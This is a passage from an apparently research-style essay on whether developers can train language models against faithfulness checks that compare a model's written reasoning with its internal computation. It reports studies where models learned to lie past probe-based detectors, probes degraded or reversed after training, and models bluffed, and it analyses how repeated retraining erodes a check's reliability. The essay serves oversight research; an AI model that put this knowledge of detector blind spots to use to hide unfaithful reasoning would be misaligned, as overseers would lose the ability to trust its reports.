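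The evidence from other tasks is thinner. On school mathematics, flagged responses fell from 3 in 500 to none, which was reported as a reduction of about 100%. At the final checkpoint, the model solved 18.3% of the programming problems, versus 21.4% after ordinary training, although its best score during training was higher. Parekh and Goyal ran each condition only once, and they state that forced early answers don't establish whether the visible steps caused the model's computation.

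Their probe reads the internal states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the finished text, rather than those of the model being trained. Cundy and Gleave's detector also reads the original model. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to correct its own factual errors, again using probes that read the original model. Their full system reduced false claims by 58%, with 10 percentage points coming from the model making fewer initial errors and the rest from corrections that the probes prompted.

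Taking the reading from a frozen copy protects it, because the trained model can affect the reading only by changing its text. For the same reason, the reading can't show what the trained model's own computation depends on. A mismatch score has to measure the model in training, so it can't have this protection.

Readings from a changing model can also go wrong when nobody trains against them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an experiment in which truth probes fell to an average AUROC of 0.376 after training that never targeted them. A value below 0.5 can mean that the model still holds the information but the probe's scores are reversed. On one task in the paper's own tests, probes scored near zero when fitted only on contexts where the model complied, and 1.000 when fitted on both compliant and deceptive contexts.

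*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports a milder failure. A probe fitted before training gave positive readings for problems whose answers could be derived and negative readings for the others. In ten runs that ended with the model bluffing, underivable problems averaged between +2 and +13, so the old cutoff tended to misclassify them. But derivable problems averaged between +22 and +27, so the two groups could still be told apart. When a score stops working, researchers should recalibrate or refit it before concluding that the model has hidden something.

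### From monitors and probes to graphs

None of these studies trained a model on the mismatch between two graphs. Baker, Yan and Hewitt, and Fu and their colleagues studied monitors that read text. Cundy and Gleave, Parekh and Goyal, and Prasad and colleagues studied probes, and the comparisons of fixed and refitted probes also belong to this second group. Applying either group's findings to graph comparisons is an inference, and parts of the analogy support opposite conclusions.

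The most worrying problem is the accuracy of current measures. Patching missed about a sixth of the necessary dependences in the invented-name puzzles, and masking scores predicted written edges barely better than distance did. If a mismatch score needs a detection rate close to the 90% that Cundy and Gleave recommend, current measures aren't ready to be training targets. Debate training also uses the debaters' own statements, which gives them many chances to find mismatches that the score misses.

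On the other hand, Cundy and Gleave deliberately rewarded undetected lies more than the truth. In ordinary training on tasks with checkable answers, an undetected mismatch needn't get more reward than a faithful argument, so the pressure on the score may be weaker. Researchers also run a deletion test afresh on the current model, so it has no fitted probe that could become outdated.

### How developers could use the check

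The most cautious policy is to keep the check for evaluation and never train on it. A low mismatch score is then better evidence, because training hasn't pushed the model towards scoring well. But a developer who finds a mismatch has to fix it by other means, and the check loses some of its independence if the developer keeps trying until a model passes.

Suppose 10% of training runs produce a faithful model. The check passes 90% of faithful models and 5% of unfaithful ones. If the developer trains one model and releases it only if it passes, the chance of releasing an unfaithful model is 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5%. If the developer retrains until a model passes, which takes about seven attempts on average, the chance is

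0.045 / (0.09 + 0.045) = 1/3

Repeated selection made the check's errors much more dangerous, even though no gradient from the check ever reached a model. A developer can reduce this effect by recording every attempt, limiting retries and reserving another check for the final decision. The reserved check will have the same problem if it often sends the developer back to retrain.

Another policy is to train on one measure and test on another. Training can then correct mismatches, while the second measure gives some independent evidence of whether the correction was real. The hint results in *CRoS* show the benefit, since the importance reward looked much worse once the researchers tested something it didn't reward. However, two measures may share a blind spot. For instance, a deletion test and a patching test can both miss an answer with two reasons that are each sufficient. The measures may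 also disagree for innocent reasons. Blocking attention and resampling agreed only weakly even in models trained on neither, so a developer needs to know how far two measures disagreed before training to recognize a widening gap, which would be a warning sign.

Developers can also leave the reward alone and change how the model learns from it, as Jia and colleagues did by limiting what the update learns from the prompt. The best argument for this is that the model isn't trained on the mismatch score, so developers can still use the score for testing. But Jia and colleagues' method made shortcuts more visible without reliably removing them. Another option is to give the model worked examples before reinforcement learning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 64 explanations from a stronger model, on eight puzzle types where importance was close to zero. By the end of training,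 importance was about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the examples. This requires good explanations to copy, and the stronger model's explanations may not describe its own computation.

The remaining policy is to train on the check directly, in tasks where this also encourages accuracy. If a task is hard to solve without writing out the steps, relying on those steps raises both accuracy and the faithfulness score, and faking the score may be harder than using the steps. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* accepts the objection to the simple version of this training for language models, but argues that the general approach deserves study. Its example is that people feel rewarded by believing that a distant friend is happy, so the human brain seems to base rewards on its own beliefs. This is a reason to study the approach, but it doesn't show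 that a particular mismatch score would stay reliable once a model is trained on it.

Direct training requires a developer to know in advance that the incentives align, and the developer may lose the check if they don't. In debate, the developer could measure part of this before training starts by taking arguments that omit a known influence, adding a sentence that discloses it, and seeing how often judges still accept them. If acceptance falls sharply, as in the example where it went from 80% to 50%, penalising mismatch would put the debater's two rewards in conflict.
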